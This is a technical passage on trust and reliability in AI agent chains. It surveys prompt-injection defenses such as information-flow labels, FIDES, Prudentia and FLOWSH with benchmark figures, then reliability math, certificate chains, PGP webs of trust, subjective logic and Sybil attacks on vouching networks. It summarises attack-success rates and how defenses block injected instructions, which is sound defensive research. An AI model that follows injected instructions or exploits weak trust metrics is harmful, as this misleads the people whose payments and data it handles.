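Researchers often measure how the rule affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with optional prompt injections. Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks, none did, but the share of banking tasks the agent completed when no attack was present fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. FIDES completed 52.5% of those tasks. The checks didn't reduce the ordinary agent's completion rate on travel tasks, because the policies let many of the travel tools run on untrusted data.

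SPA's stricter checks lowered task completion on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0% with the small model GPT-5.4-nano. They had little measurable benefit, since attacks succeeded in only 0.4% of runs without them. Planning before reading any tool output had already stopped nearly all the attacks. But these attacks plant instructions, so they are a weak test of defenses against false data such as a forged account number.

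Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defenses because agents without label checks commonly ask a person to approve consequential actions. They therefore counted those approvals too. With GPT-5 and no approvals allowed, an ordinary agent completed 35.1% of AgentDojo tasks, FIDES 57.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, 72.7%. With unlimited approvals, the ordinary agent completed 72.3% and Prudentia 80.0%. Prudentia tells the planner about the labels and policies so that the planner can work around them, and it can ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which raises that data's label to trusted.

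*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. FLOWSH applies labels to shell commands, the typed commands an agent uses to run programs and handle files. It monitors which files and websites a command reads, joins their labels, and holds back changes to files until it checks them against the policy. The comparison included 17 office-style "knowledge tasks" and Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three runs of each task.

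| Tasks completed | Knowledge tasks, no approvals | Knowledge tasks, with approvals | Terminal-Bench, no approvals | Terminal-Bench, with approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 94.1% | 96.1% | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| Simple labeling | 35.3% | 60.8% | 21.3% | 67.8% |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 88.2% | 61.8% | 67.8% |

In the "no restrictions" row, the approval setting requires a person to approve every action whose safety the system can't guarantee. The unrestricted agent needed 6.7 approvals per completed knowledge task, compared with 1.2 for FLOWSH, and 9.7 compared with 0.4 on Terminal-Bench. For the security test, Kim and colleagues assumed that an attacker gains full control of the model's output once malicious text reaches it. Without approvals, all 51 attacks on the unrestricted agent succeeded, and all 40 on FLOWSH failed.

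The results with approvals assume an ideal approver who rejects every call that an attack has influenced. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate.

Without approvals, FLOWSH completed all 18 runs of knowledge tasks that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Of those 33 runs, it completed all 6 that involved no confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 that did. The policy explains most of this difference, because it lets an agent send public data anywhere but restricts where confidential data can go after the agent has read something untrusted.

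## The product rule: multiplying reliabilities along the chain

The product rule lowers the score at every step that can fail, whereas the minimum rule uses only the score of the weakest link. The product rule applies to the accuracy of a claim, not to authority.

### Where the multiplication comes from

For the right account number to reach memory, the notice must be right, and the scraper, the extraction tool and the summarizer must each preserve it. The chance of all four is the chance that the notice is right, times the chance that the scraper works given a right notice, times the chance that the extraction tool works given that both earlier steps went well, and so on. This always holds. If the steps also fail independently of one another, the conditions make no difference, and each step's overall success rate will do:

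0.60 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.503

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the general case. If each of *N* steps fails with probability ε, the chance of success is (1 − ε)^*N*. This assumes that the steps fail independently and that the final answer is right if and only if every step is. Under these assumptions, small error rates build up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that if each step is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them succeed falls below one half at the 69th step.

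In principle, the product rule doesn't need the independence assumption. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the product is exact, however dependent the steps are, if each factor is the step's success rate given that all earlier steps succeeded. A company could get the summarizer's rate by testing it only on correct extractions from correct notices. Finding enough of these is difficult because runs without any earlier error become rare as chains get longer.

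### How far dependence can move the result

Suppose a hundred such notices pass through the chain. Forty are wrong from the start, the scraper spoils five, the extraction tool two and the summarizer ten. If no two of these failures affect the same notice, 57 notices end up wrong and 43 arrive correct. If the tools fail only on notices that were already wrong, 60 arrive correct. If the failures are independent, about 50 arrive correct.

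For *m* steps with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the range is

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ − (*m* − 1)) ≤ chance that every step succeeds ≤ the lowest *p*

These limits are the Fréchet bounds. Under Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate failure chances, here 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.57, which also gives the lower bound of 1 − 0.57 = 0.43. The upper bound is the minimum rule, so 0.60 is the highest value that the four figures allow.

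Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) note in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that neither bound can be improved without more information, and that the lower bound is often useless. For example, it is zero for four components that each succeed 75% of the time.

With two steps, one more number is enough to find the exact answer. Lin and colleagues give the formula

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

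where ρ is the correlation between the two steps' successes. For two summarizers with a fidelity of 0.90, the result is 0.81 if ρ is 0, 0.855 if it is 0.5, and 0.90 if it is 1. In Lin and colleagues' most extreme example, one coin toss decides both steps. Each works half the time, so the product is one quarter. If both work on heads, the true figure is one half, and if one works on heads and the other on tails, it is zero. Beyond two steps, even the correlations between all the pairs don't determine the answer.

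### Hops that share a model

A company may well use one language model for several hops, and copies of a model tend to fail on the same inputs. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this with two copies of a small Mistral model on 6,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy. The first copy handed its work to the second, and ordinary code scored both. The first passed 60.6% of the tasks and the second about 63%, so the product rule predicts that both copies would pass the same task 38% of the time. They did so 59.7% of the time, close to the 60.6% that the minimum rule gives.

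Sharing a model explains only part of the overlap in failures. The overlap shrank when another company's model replaced the second copy, but both agents still passed 58.3% of the tasks, compared with a predicted 39%. Some tasks are hard for any model, and a poor handoff from the first agent can also spoil the second agent's work.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap in longer chains. It tests agents on software tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks, so the product rule predicts a success rate of about 35% on chains of twenty, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Some of the difference comes from the grading, since a chain doesn't have to pass every intermediate check again. The paper attributes the rest to correlated competence, meaning that a model that copes with the early parts of a simulated system tends to cope with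 the later parts too.

Failures can also be linked because an agent keeps its earlier mistakes in its context. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures showing that edits by SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) estimates that an agent's error rate per step rises from 3.4% to 23.9% when a failed attempt is still in the context. This estimate is rough because it comes from fitting a model to two published success rates and assuming eight steps per task.

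Studies disagree about whether it helps to use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same company or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no consistent benefit from changing the company once the models already differed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested small models on rough numerical estimates, found no detectable difference between models of one family and unrelated ones. But errors were more correlated between two answers from the same model (0.73 to 0.91) than between answers from different models (0.37 to 0.60).

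In all these cases, failures overlap more than they would by chance, so multiplying the overall reliabilities underestimates the chain's reliability. For the supplier's payment, this mistake is fairly harmless because it leads to an unnecessary phone call.

### True claims from broken chains

The figure of 0.503 is the chance that every step worked. A note can be right even if a step failed, so the full calculation is

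P(note is right) = P(every step worked) + P(some step failed) × P(note is right anyway, given a failure)

The product rule sets the last factor to zero, which is reasonable for an account number but less so for a claim with only two possible values.

Suppose the note records only whether the supplier has changed banks, and every error turns a yes into a no or the reverse. Two errors then cancel. The notice is right with probability 0.60. After the scraper, the claim is right if both steps worked or both failed, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59. The same calculation gives 0.586 after the extraction tool and 0.569 after the summarizer. The general formula is

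½ + ½(2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)…(2*p*ₙ − 1)

and here it gives ½ + ½(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.96 × 0.8) = 0.569. As such a chain grows, this figure approaches 0.5, the same as a coin toss, while the product approaches zero. A very low product therefore doesn't mean that the claim is probably false. It means that the chain has probably broken somewhere, which is little evidence either way.

Errors cancel less often when there are more possible values. If the value is a single digit and every wrong digit is equally likely, the chance of a correct result is 0.510, already close to the product of the reliabilities.

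Errors in ordinary prose seldom cancel this way. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly machine-translated texts and found that longer chains distorted them more, although less random output and stricter prompts reduced the distortion. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) reports that when agents relay facts to one another, the result depends mainly on how accurately each agent copies them. An agent that can check the original web page has a better chance of catching and correcting a mistake, but the summarizer in the supplier chain never receives the page.

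### Two systems that multiply

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory for teams of agents. The memory traces each stored note back through its ancestors, multiplies six factors to get a score called path trust, and caps that score at 1.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Source trust | lowest trust among the recorded sources, or 0.80 if there are none |
| Path integrity | 1, multiplied by 0.25 if an ancestor is untrusted or poisoned, 0.45 if one is private and 0.15 if one is revoked |
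| Transformation | 1, less 0.10 for a summary, 0.08 for a message between agents and 0.03 for each transformation, but at least 0.35 |
| Permission | 1 if the agent may read the note, otherwise 0 |
| Verification | 1, plus 0.05 for each highly trusted ancestor, up to 1.20 |
| Writer reliability | 0.95 by default |

This is only loosely a product, since the first factor is a minimum and the third adds up losses. The constants are settings, not measured error rates, so the result isn't a probability. For the supplier's note, a source trust of 0.60, the default writer reliability of 0.95, and a loss of 0.16 for the extraction and summary give 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.84, or about 0.48. The system requires 0.60 for ordinary actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones, so it would not let the agent pay. If the page were labeled untrusted, the score would be 0.12.

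The formula includes permission, but the system also removes forbidden notes before ranking the rest. Wang and colleagues explain that if permission were only a large penalty, a close enough match to the query could still outweigh it. The same reasoning applies to authority.

They tested the system with a small language model on 2,700 synthetic office, software and research tasks, then tested it again with parts removed. "Task success" in the table counts any safe response when the proposed action should not go ahead, while an "exact decision" must match the benchmark's answer. The last row is a separate system that labels each note in a similar way but doesn't trace what the note was derived from.

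| Version | Task success | Exact decision | Unsafe actions | Successful poisoning attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% | 72.7% | 1.5% | 0% |
| No path trust | 87.4% | 56.4% | 8.6% | 0% |
| No check before actions | 69.4% | 42.6% | 27.0% | 34.9% |
| Each note's own labels only | 74.7% | 46.4% | 20.8% | 36.4% |

Path trust reduced unsafe actions, but the poisoning attacks failed even without it. A separate rule blocks any high-risk action that relies on a note with a tainted ancestor, regardless of the note's score. That rule works much like the minimum rule with two labels. The experiment also removed path trust instead of replacing it with a simpler score, so it doesn't show that multiplying works better than taking the minimum. The tasks came from templates, and each version ran only once.

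*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines the two rules explicitly. A skill is an add-on that gives an agent a new ability, such as searching files, and it may depend on other skills. Its effective trust is its own score times the lowest score among its direct and indirect dependencies. Because the formula takes a minimum, a dependency shared by several skills counts only once, which avoids part of the shared-ancestor problem from database provenance. If we treat the summarizer as the skill and the earlier steps as its dependencies, the supplier chain scores 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54.

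The formula gives 0.81 to a skill with a score of 0.90, whether it has one dependency that also scores 0.90 or ten. With ten, multiplying all eleven scores would give 0.31. The formula seems too generous for malicious code, since every extra dependency gives an attacker another opportunity.

### One step logged as two

If a program assigns a default score to each logged step, the result depends on how finely the log divides the work. Suppose the scraper's log changes so that downloading the page and stripping out the formatting are separate entries, each with a default of 0.95. The supplier's score falls from 0.503 to 0.478, although the software has done the same work. A tool with a detailed log would score worse than one whose log omits steps, when a company should want the opposite.

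Measured rates avoid this problem. If the whole scraper preserves the meaning 95% of the time, the rates for its two halves must multiply to 0.95, provided the second is measured only on successful downloads. *MAP-Graph* uses default values and subtracts 0.03 for each extra transformation, down to a floor of 0.35. Bhardwaj's formula gives the same result when one dependency is split into two with the same score.

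Even with measurements, someone has to decide what counts as a success. Suppose the scraper keeps every word of a page but loses the layout of a table, so the extraction tool can't match account numbers to suppliers. The scraper succeeded by its own standard. Lin and colleagues consider a stricter standard, under which a step succeeds only if the whole task can still succeed afterwards. The chain then works exactly when every step does, but nobody can observe such success while the agent is running, and estimating it is as hard as estimating the reliability of the whole chain.

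### Unknown sources and bad ones

The product rule has no natural value for an untested source. A score of 0.10 could mean that nine in ten of the source's past notices were false, or that the system has no record of the source and gave it a low score by default. The difference matters because when a source is wrong about 90% of yes-or-no questions, the opposite of its answer is usually right.

Bhardwaj's scores for skills don't distinguish missing evidence from evidence of a problem. A skill's own score is a weighted average of four signals, with default weights of 0.3 for its publisher's identity, 0.3 for an analysis of its code, 0.2 for its use by others and 0.2 for its security record. An anonymous publisher scores 0 on the first signal, and a new skill scores 0 on the third. A new, anonymous skill with clean code therefore gets 0.5, while a popular skill from a verified organization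 gets 0.7 even if the analysis has just found a critical violation in its code. Scores also decay toward zero, halving about every 69 days without an update.

*ReputationChain* (2026), a trust system for supply chains, lets scores drift toward a neutral value rather than zero, because decay toward zero would treat inactivity as failure. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) starts an agent with no record at 0.5 and returns idle agents to that value with a half-life of 30 days. But when scores are multiplied, the neutral value is 1. Each unknown hop at 0.5 halves the score, so five of them reduce it by a factor of 32.

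The default of 0.80 in *MAP-Graph* has the opposite effect. If the memory records that the supplier's note came from a page with a trust of 0.60, the first factor is 0.60. If that link is missing, the factor is 0.80, so the note is trusted more when the record of its source is lost.

A system could store the amount of evidence along with the reliability score. Subjective logic, which webs of trust can use, has a separate number for uncertainty. For high-stakes decisions, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* replaces an agent's success rate with the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. An agent that has been right three times out of three gets 0.44, and one that has been right 300 times out of 300 gets 0.99. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 error-free trials to show with 95% confidence that an error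 rate is below 10%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. The trials must be independent and resemble the cases the tool will handle.

### Adding a check

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, extends the product rule to agents that delegate work to other agents and check what comes back. If a hop succeeds with probability *r* and a check catches a share *v* of its errors, the hop's effective reliability becomes

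*r*′ = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *v*)

Suppose an employee compares each notice with the supplier's earlier letters and catches half of the false ones. The source's reliability rises from 0.60 to 0.80, which raises the chain's reliability from 0.503 to 0.670. Catching half of the summarizer's errors instead would raise the chain's reliability only to 0.531, and catching half of the extraction tool's errors would raise it only to 0.508. A check that catches a given share of a step's errors therefore helps the chain most when applied to the least reliable step. Boole's inequality gives a lower bound on the chain's reliability without assuming independence, and checking the source raises that bound from 0.43 to 0.63.

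The formula counts every caught error as a success, which is valid if the employee then phones the supplier and gets the correct number. If the employee only discards the caught notices, 60 correct notices and 20 wrong ones remain out of every hundred, so the source's reliability is 0.75 and the chain's is 0.628. The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which the check rejects a correct notice.

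A check is less useful if it fails on the same inputs as the step it checks. When failures tend to coincide like this, the product rule underestimates the reliability of a chain but overestimates the benefit of checks and backups. In another of Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, agents worked on the same tasks without seeing one another's output. When at least one of two copies of the same model failed a task, both failed it 83% to 85% of the time. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) asked three copies of a model to judge a teammate. With Claude models, all three were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, mostly because some teammates were hard for any model to judge.

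*R-BED* recommends the Fréchet bounds for such cases unless there is evidence of independence. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both fail together 2% of the time if they are independent, but could do so up to 10% of the time if they are not.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) underestimates the effect of correlated errors. It proposes having several agents vote on each step, with a target of 3.4 errors per million, and concludes that eleven agents with a 5% error rate could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. But its own bound on the vote's error rate is (1 − ρ) times the rate for independent agents plus ρ times the rate for one agent, where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of just 0.1 therefore allows about 5,000 errors per million.

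Asking the summarizing model to reread its own summary would therefore be a weak check on the supplier's payment. Calling the supplier's registered contact is much better, because a misleading web page or a model's blind spot is unlikely to affect the contact's answer.

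## Certificate chains and webs of trust

Before the company relies on the supplier's website or phone number, it has to know that they belong to the supplier. Software checks this kind of claim with digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to produce signatures, and anyone can check them with the signer's public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. Anyone who relies on a certificate must decide whether to trust its signer, who may in turn hold a certificate from someone else.

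### How a browser checks a chain

X.509 is the standard format for website certificates, and the organizations that issue them are called certificate authorities. When someone opens the supplier's site, the site sends its own certificate and usually those of the authorities above it. The chain ends at a root authority whose key is already on a list in the browser or operating system. The software then checks that

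- each signature matches the public key in the next certificate up;
- every certificate is in date and, as far as the software can tell, nobody has revoked it;
- every certificate above the site's own has a mark that allows its holder to issue certificates;
- no authority has exceeded its path length limit (with a limit of 0, it may certify websites but not further authorities);
- the names respect any name constraints, which might confine an authority to one company's web addresses;
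- the site's certificate contains the address the user asked for.

A certificate chain is invalid if any link fails a check, however sound the other links are. This is the minimum rule, under which a chain is only as trusted as its least trusted link, applied with two labels, valid and invalid. One check is whether each certificate used to sign another is marked as allowed to do so. In 2002, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike showed that Internet Explorer didn't look for this mark, so the owner of any ordinary website certificate could sign a certificate for any other site and the browser would accept it.

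A browser accepts a certificate if at least one valid chain links it to any root on the browser's list. Browsers trust more than a hundred roots, most of which may certify any address on the internet. This works like the max-min semiring, in which a chain gets the lowest trust value along it and the certificate gets the highest value among its chains. Because an attacker can choose which chain to present, a website is only as safe as the most careless authority on the list.

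### DigiNotar

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates. One covered Google's websites, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted 531 false certificates and about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all Iranian, that had encountered the Google one.

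The false certificate for Google's sites passed the standard checks because DigiNotar's key had signed it and DigiNotar was on the browsers' lists of trusted authorities. Chrome warned its users only because Google had given it a separate list of the keys to expect for Google's sites. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists, and the company went bankrupt in September 2011.

A valid chain shows who signed a statement but doesn't show that the statement is true. A certificate usually confirms only that its holder controls a web address. An intruder on the supplier's web server can post a forged notice under the supplier's genuine certificate, and a fraudster can get a valid certificate for a lookalike address. In the supplier example, the certificate helps the scraper fetch the page unaltered, which improves hop fidelity, but the notice's source reliability is still 0.60.

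Checking the authority itself is difficult. *Dynamics, robustness and fragility of trust* (2008) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. Users need trustworthy recommenders to choose merchants or keys, but they can judge a recommender only by trying some of what it recommends.

### Introducers in PGP

In PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, users sign one another's keys, and each user decides whose signatures to accept. The resulting network is called a web of trust, and it needs no central authority.

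The program separates two judgments: whether a key belongs to the person named on it, and how far the user trusts that person as an introducer, someone who checks other people's keys before signing them. By default, GnuPG, a free program of the same kind, accepts a key if one fully trusted introducer or three marginally trusted ones have signed it. The introducers' own keys must also be valid, and the chain back to the user can have at most five steps.

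Requiring three signatures makes sense if the signers checked the key owner's identity separately. If all three accepted the same forged passport at one meeting, or if one person created all three signing keys, the second and third signatures add no evidence.

In this classic model, trust in introducers doesn't spread automatically. Suppose the company's accountant fully trusts Ann as an introducer, and Ann fully trusts Bob. The accountant's software can use Ann's signature to verify that Bob's key belongs to him, but it ignores Bob's signatures on other keys until the accountant also rates Bob as a trusted introducer.

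### Trusting statements and trusting recommendations

Beth, Borcherding and Klein (1994), in *Valuation of Trust in Open Networks*, made the same distinction for networks in general. Direct trust is trust in someone's ability to do a task, while recommendation trust is trust in their judgment and honesty when they recommend others for it. Later work calls these functional trust and referral trust. Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014) explain in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* that a valid trust chain has functional trust in its last link and referral trust in all the earlier ones.

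This is one reason trust is not generally transitive. If Alice trusts Bob to repair her car and Bob trusts Carol to repair his, Alice still needs a reason to trust Bob's judgment of other mechanics. If Bob trusts Carol to look after his children, Alice learns nothing about Carol's skill with cars. Bob may also be less demanding than Alice, or have given Carol only easy jobs.

Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, write that trust is transitive "albeit with some reduction". But they also stress that trust depends on context. For example, someone might take professional advice from a contact on LinkedIn but not financial advice from one on Instagram. Reducing a trust score at every link therefore can't correct for a change of subject partway through the chain.

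### Putting numbers on the links

Beth and colleagues calculated trust from experience. After *p* good experiences and no bad ones, direct trust is 1 − α^*p*, where α is a high level of reliability such as 0.99. The result is roughly the probability that the other party's reliability exceeds α. One bad experience ends direct trust, but recommendation trust falls to zero only when bad experiences with the people recommended equal or outnumber good ones.

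Two recommendation links are multiplied. A recommendation link with value *V*₁ followed by direct trust *V*₂ gives

1 − (1 − *V*₂)^*V*₁

which amounts to accepting a share *V*₁ of the recommender's good experiences. In Beth and colleagues' example, A trusts B's recommendations at 0.83, B trusts E's at 0.70, and E trusts G directly at 0.90. The recommendation links multiply to 0.581, and A's trust in G is 1 − 0.10^0.581, or 0.738. Multiplying all three numbers would give only 0.523.

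A second path also reaches G through E. A fully accepts C's recommendations, but C trusts E's at only 0.10, so this path gives 0.206. A third path, through D and F, gives 0.204. All three together give 0.637, less than the first path alone, because the first two paths both pass on E's own experiences. The formula averages B's and C's views of E instead of counting those experiences twice. Only F contributes new evidence. Adding a path can therefore lower the score, and Beth and colleagues advise combining paths only when all of them are known.

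With α at 0.99, the final 0.637 corresponds to about a hundred good experiences in a row, not to a 64% success rate for G. For a task worth 100 units that fails if any of its hundred steps goes wrong, the model still gives an expected loss of 49.5 units.

The formula is also easy to manipulate because it treats each distinct final recommender as new evidence. If D invented nine more recommenders with the same ratings as F, the ten paths through D would give about 0.90 instead of 0.204. Creating false identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack.

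Ueli Maurer's *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* (1996) assigns probabilities to separate statements, such as "this key is Carol's" and "Carol is reliable when she certifies keys". Higher levels of trust allow someone to recommend other certifiers, or people who recommend certifiers. Alice's confidence in Bob's key is the probability that enough of these statements are true for her to derive that the key is his. This calculation uses the method of possible situations from database provenance, so it counts a link shared by several paths only once. If every path to Bob runs through Carol, and Alice's confidence in Carol is 0.8, her confidence in Bob's key cannot exceed 0.8, however many paths there are.

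Michael Reiter and Stuart Stubblebine's *Toward acceptable metrics of authentication* (1997) and its longer successor, *Authentication Metric Analysis and Design* (1999), set out principles for such metrics and show where earlier ones violate them. A metric's inputs should have an unambiguous meaning, and its output should translate into an ordinary sentence. The metric should use all the relevant information, give a meaningful result when some is missing, and be quick to compute. It should resist manipulation by dishonest participants, and its designers should state how much damage such participants can still do. It should leave decisions that software can't make accurately to the user. Beth and colleagues' metric does poorly on missing information and on resistance to manipulation.

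Reiter and Stubblebine proposed their own metric, which measures trust in money. Each certifier states how much it will pay if its certificate proves false, and the metric is the least that certifiers would owe in total if the key turned out to be wrong. If two paths lead to a key, and every certifier on them is liable for $10,000 except the last, which both paths share and which is liable for $5,000, then the key is insured for $5,000. A company about to pay a $50,000 invoice could see that this insurance would cover only a tenth of it.

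*Path independence for authentication in large-scale systems* (1997) argues for using several paths to authenticate a key. If three paths have no intermediary in common, an attacker has to corrupt at least one intermediary on each path to make all three agree on a false key. The same reasoning supports asking two separate people to approve a change of trust label. But paths that appear independent may not be, because one person can own keys on several of them.

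### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed in the 1990s and applied to keys in *A subjective metric of authentication* (1998), distinguishes a bad record from no record, which a single score can't do. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *p* observations in favor of a claim and *n* against it, they are

*p*/(*p* + *n* + 2), *n*/(*p* + *n* + 2) and 2/(*p* + *n* + 2)

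With no observations, the opinion is (0, 0, 1).

If Bob gives Alice his opinion of a claim, she discounts it by her trust in his recommendations. Writing her trust as (*b*₁, *d*₁, *u*₁) and his opinion as (*b*₂, *d*₂, *u*₂), her new opinion is

- belief = *b*₁*b*₂
- disbelief = *b*₁*d*₂
- uncertainty = *d*₁ + *u*₁ + *b*₁*u*₂

For example, if her trust is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and his opinion is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), her belief is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, her disbelief is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and her uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

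| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Observations for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's trust in Bob | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 16 and 2 |
| Bob's opinion | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 7 and 1 |
| Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 3.1 and 0.4 |

Belief falls as it does under the product rule, but the lost belief becomes uncertainty rather than disbelief. To turn an opinion into a single probability, subjective logic multiplies the uncertainty by a base rate and adds the result to the belief. The base rate is often one half, which would give 0.80 for Bob and 0.74 for Alice. One half is much too high for an account number, because a number chosen at random is almost certainly wrong.

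Whether a stranger or a known liar tells Alice something, she ends up at (0, 0, 1). This seems sensible, since a liar who knew that Alice believed the opposite of whatever he said could exploit her.

Subjective logic combines independent opinions by adding up the observations behind them. Škorić and colleagues show that discounting opinions before combining them can give a different result from discounting them afterwards. In their example, Bob tests the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and again on Tuesday. If Alice discounts each day's opinion and then combines them, she gets (0.314, 0.341, 0.345). If Bob combines them first and Alice discounts the result, she gets (0.227, 0.324, 0.449). The first method counts her trust in Bob twice and makes her too certain. The usual remedy is to write the calculation so that every link appears only once, but this is impossible for some networks,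 and users then have to discard links.

Škorić and colleagues also object that discounting can lose most of Bob's evidence. Suppose Alice's trust in Bob rests on 18 good experiences and no bad ones, which gives (0.9, 0, 0.1), and Bob reports a million successes and no failures. Her discounted opinion is again about (0.9, 0, 0.1), or 18 observations' worth. Their replacement multiplies Bob's observations by a factor that depends on her trust. With a factor of 0.8, a report of 7 successes and 1 failure becomes 5.6 and 0.8, and her opinion is about (0.67, 0.10, 0.24). Under this rule, the order of calculation makes no difference. But Alice would also count 800,000 of the million reported successes, so a recommender who exaggerates could outweigh everyone else. Jøsang's cap therefore looks safer for payments.

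Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, want such a cap but think Jøsang's version is slightly wrong. They argue that if Bob is certain of a claim, Alice's opinion of it should equal her trust in Bob, here (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Jøsang's formula gives (0.8, 0, 0.2), which turns her disbelief into uncertainty. Cerutti and colleagues designed and tested four alternative discounting operators, each together with a new way of averaging opinions, on simulated networks of 50 agents that told the truth with different probabilities. One agent explored each network and estimated how truthful the others were.

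The best alternative beat Jøsang's operators by "5%" on one measure and "56%" on another. These figures compare how often and how clearly each method came closer to the truth, and are not reductions in error. The median error in the estimated probability fell only from 0.144 to 0.141, and the other three alternatives did worse than Jøsang's operators on this measure. The 56% gain came from a measure that compares all three parts of an opinion with an ideal opinion that has no uncertainty, so it favors methods that express less uncertainty. Cerutti and colleagues changed the discounting and the averaging together, so their results don't show which change helped.

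Researchers still use these operators. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) attaches opinions to a neural network's inputs and learned parameters and passes those opinions through a parallel network. Within a layer, it averages the opinions instead of adding up the evidence, because adding would make wide layers look almost certain just for having many inputs.

### Distrust in a real network

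Members of Epinions, a product review website, could mark one another as trusted or distrusted. In *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) obtained 841,372 of these marks, 85% of them trust, from a network of 131,829 members. They hid 3,250 marks, one at a time, and used 81 schemes to predict each from the rest.

The best scheme was wrong 6.4% of the time, against about 15% for always guessing "trust". On a balanced set with equal numbers of trust and distrust marks, its error rate was 14.7%, against 50% for guessing. It passed trust along a chain of members but used distrust only in the last link, so members' judgments had no effect on predictions for people who distrusted them. With the other settings unchanged, the error rates on the two sets were 7.7% and 18.0% when the scheme ignored distrust, and 7.9% and 18.0% when it passed distrust along the whole chain.

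Distrust doesn't chain well because its meaning is unclear after the first step. If Alice distrusts Bob and Bob distrusts Carol, multiplying the two negative values makes Carol trustworthy to Alice, as if an enemy's enemy were a friend. But if Alice distrusts Bob's judgment, Carol may be even less trustworthy than Bob, since even he finds her unreliable. When a chain loops back to Alice, multiplication can also imply that she distrusts herself.

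The experiment gives only modest support for following chains at all. Guha and colleagues also tried a scheme that assumes people who trust the same members will agree about others, and it was wrong 6.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for a scheme that followed chains directly. The method of turning a final score into a yes or no mattered more. With the best scheme's other settings fixed, changing only this step varied the error rate on the balanced set from 14.7% to 25.3%.

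Most of the hidden marks connected members who were only two steps apart, so the results provide little evidence about long chains. The schemes were also tested on predicting whom a member would trust, not whether that person's reviews were accurate.

### Agents that vouch for one another

AI agents from different companies may also need to judge one another without a central authority. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, describe a prototype in which agents publish signed statements through a network of relay servers. One kind of statement vouches for another agent's ability at some task, with a confidence *w* between 0 and 1. To compute its trust in a stranger, an agent finds the paths of such statements that lead there, up to four steps long, and calculates

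trust = 1 − ∏ (1 − *d*^*k* × the product of the *w*s on the path)

where ∏ multiplies over all paths, *k* is the number of steps in a path, and *d* is a decay factor, normally 0.5. Each path gets a product, reduced by half for every step, and a noisy-OR, which is another name for the independence formula from the database section, combines the paths. A path with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 is worth 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.18, and two separate paths like it give 0.33.

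When paths share a step, the result is too high. Larsen and Moghaddam calculate that the excess is at most 1/16 for a pair of two-step paths with one step in common. With more paths it can be much larger. Suppose one real agent vouches for an attacker, who creates twenty fake agents that all vouch for a fraudulent service. With full confidence at every step, the twenty paths give 0.93. But they all depend on the first step, which has a value of only 0.5, so counting that step once gives just under 0.50.

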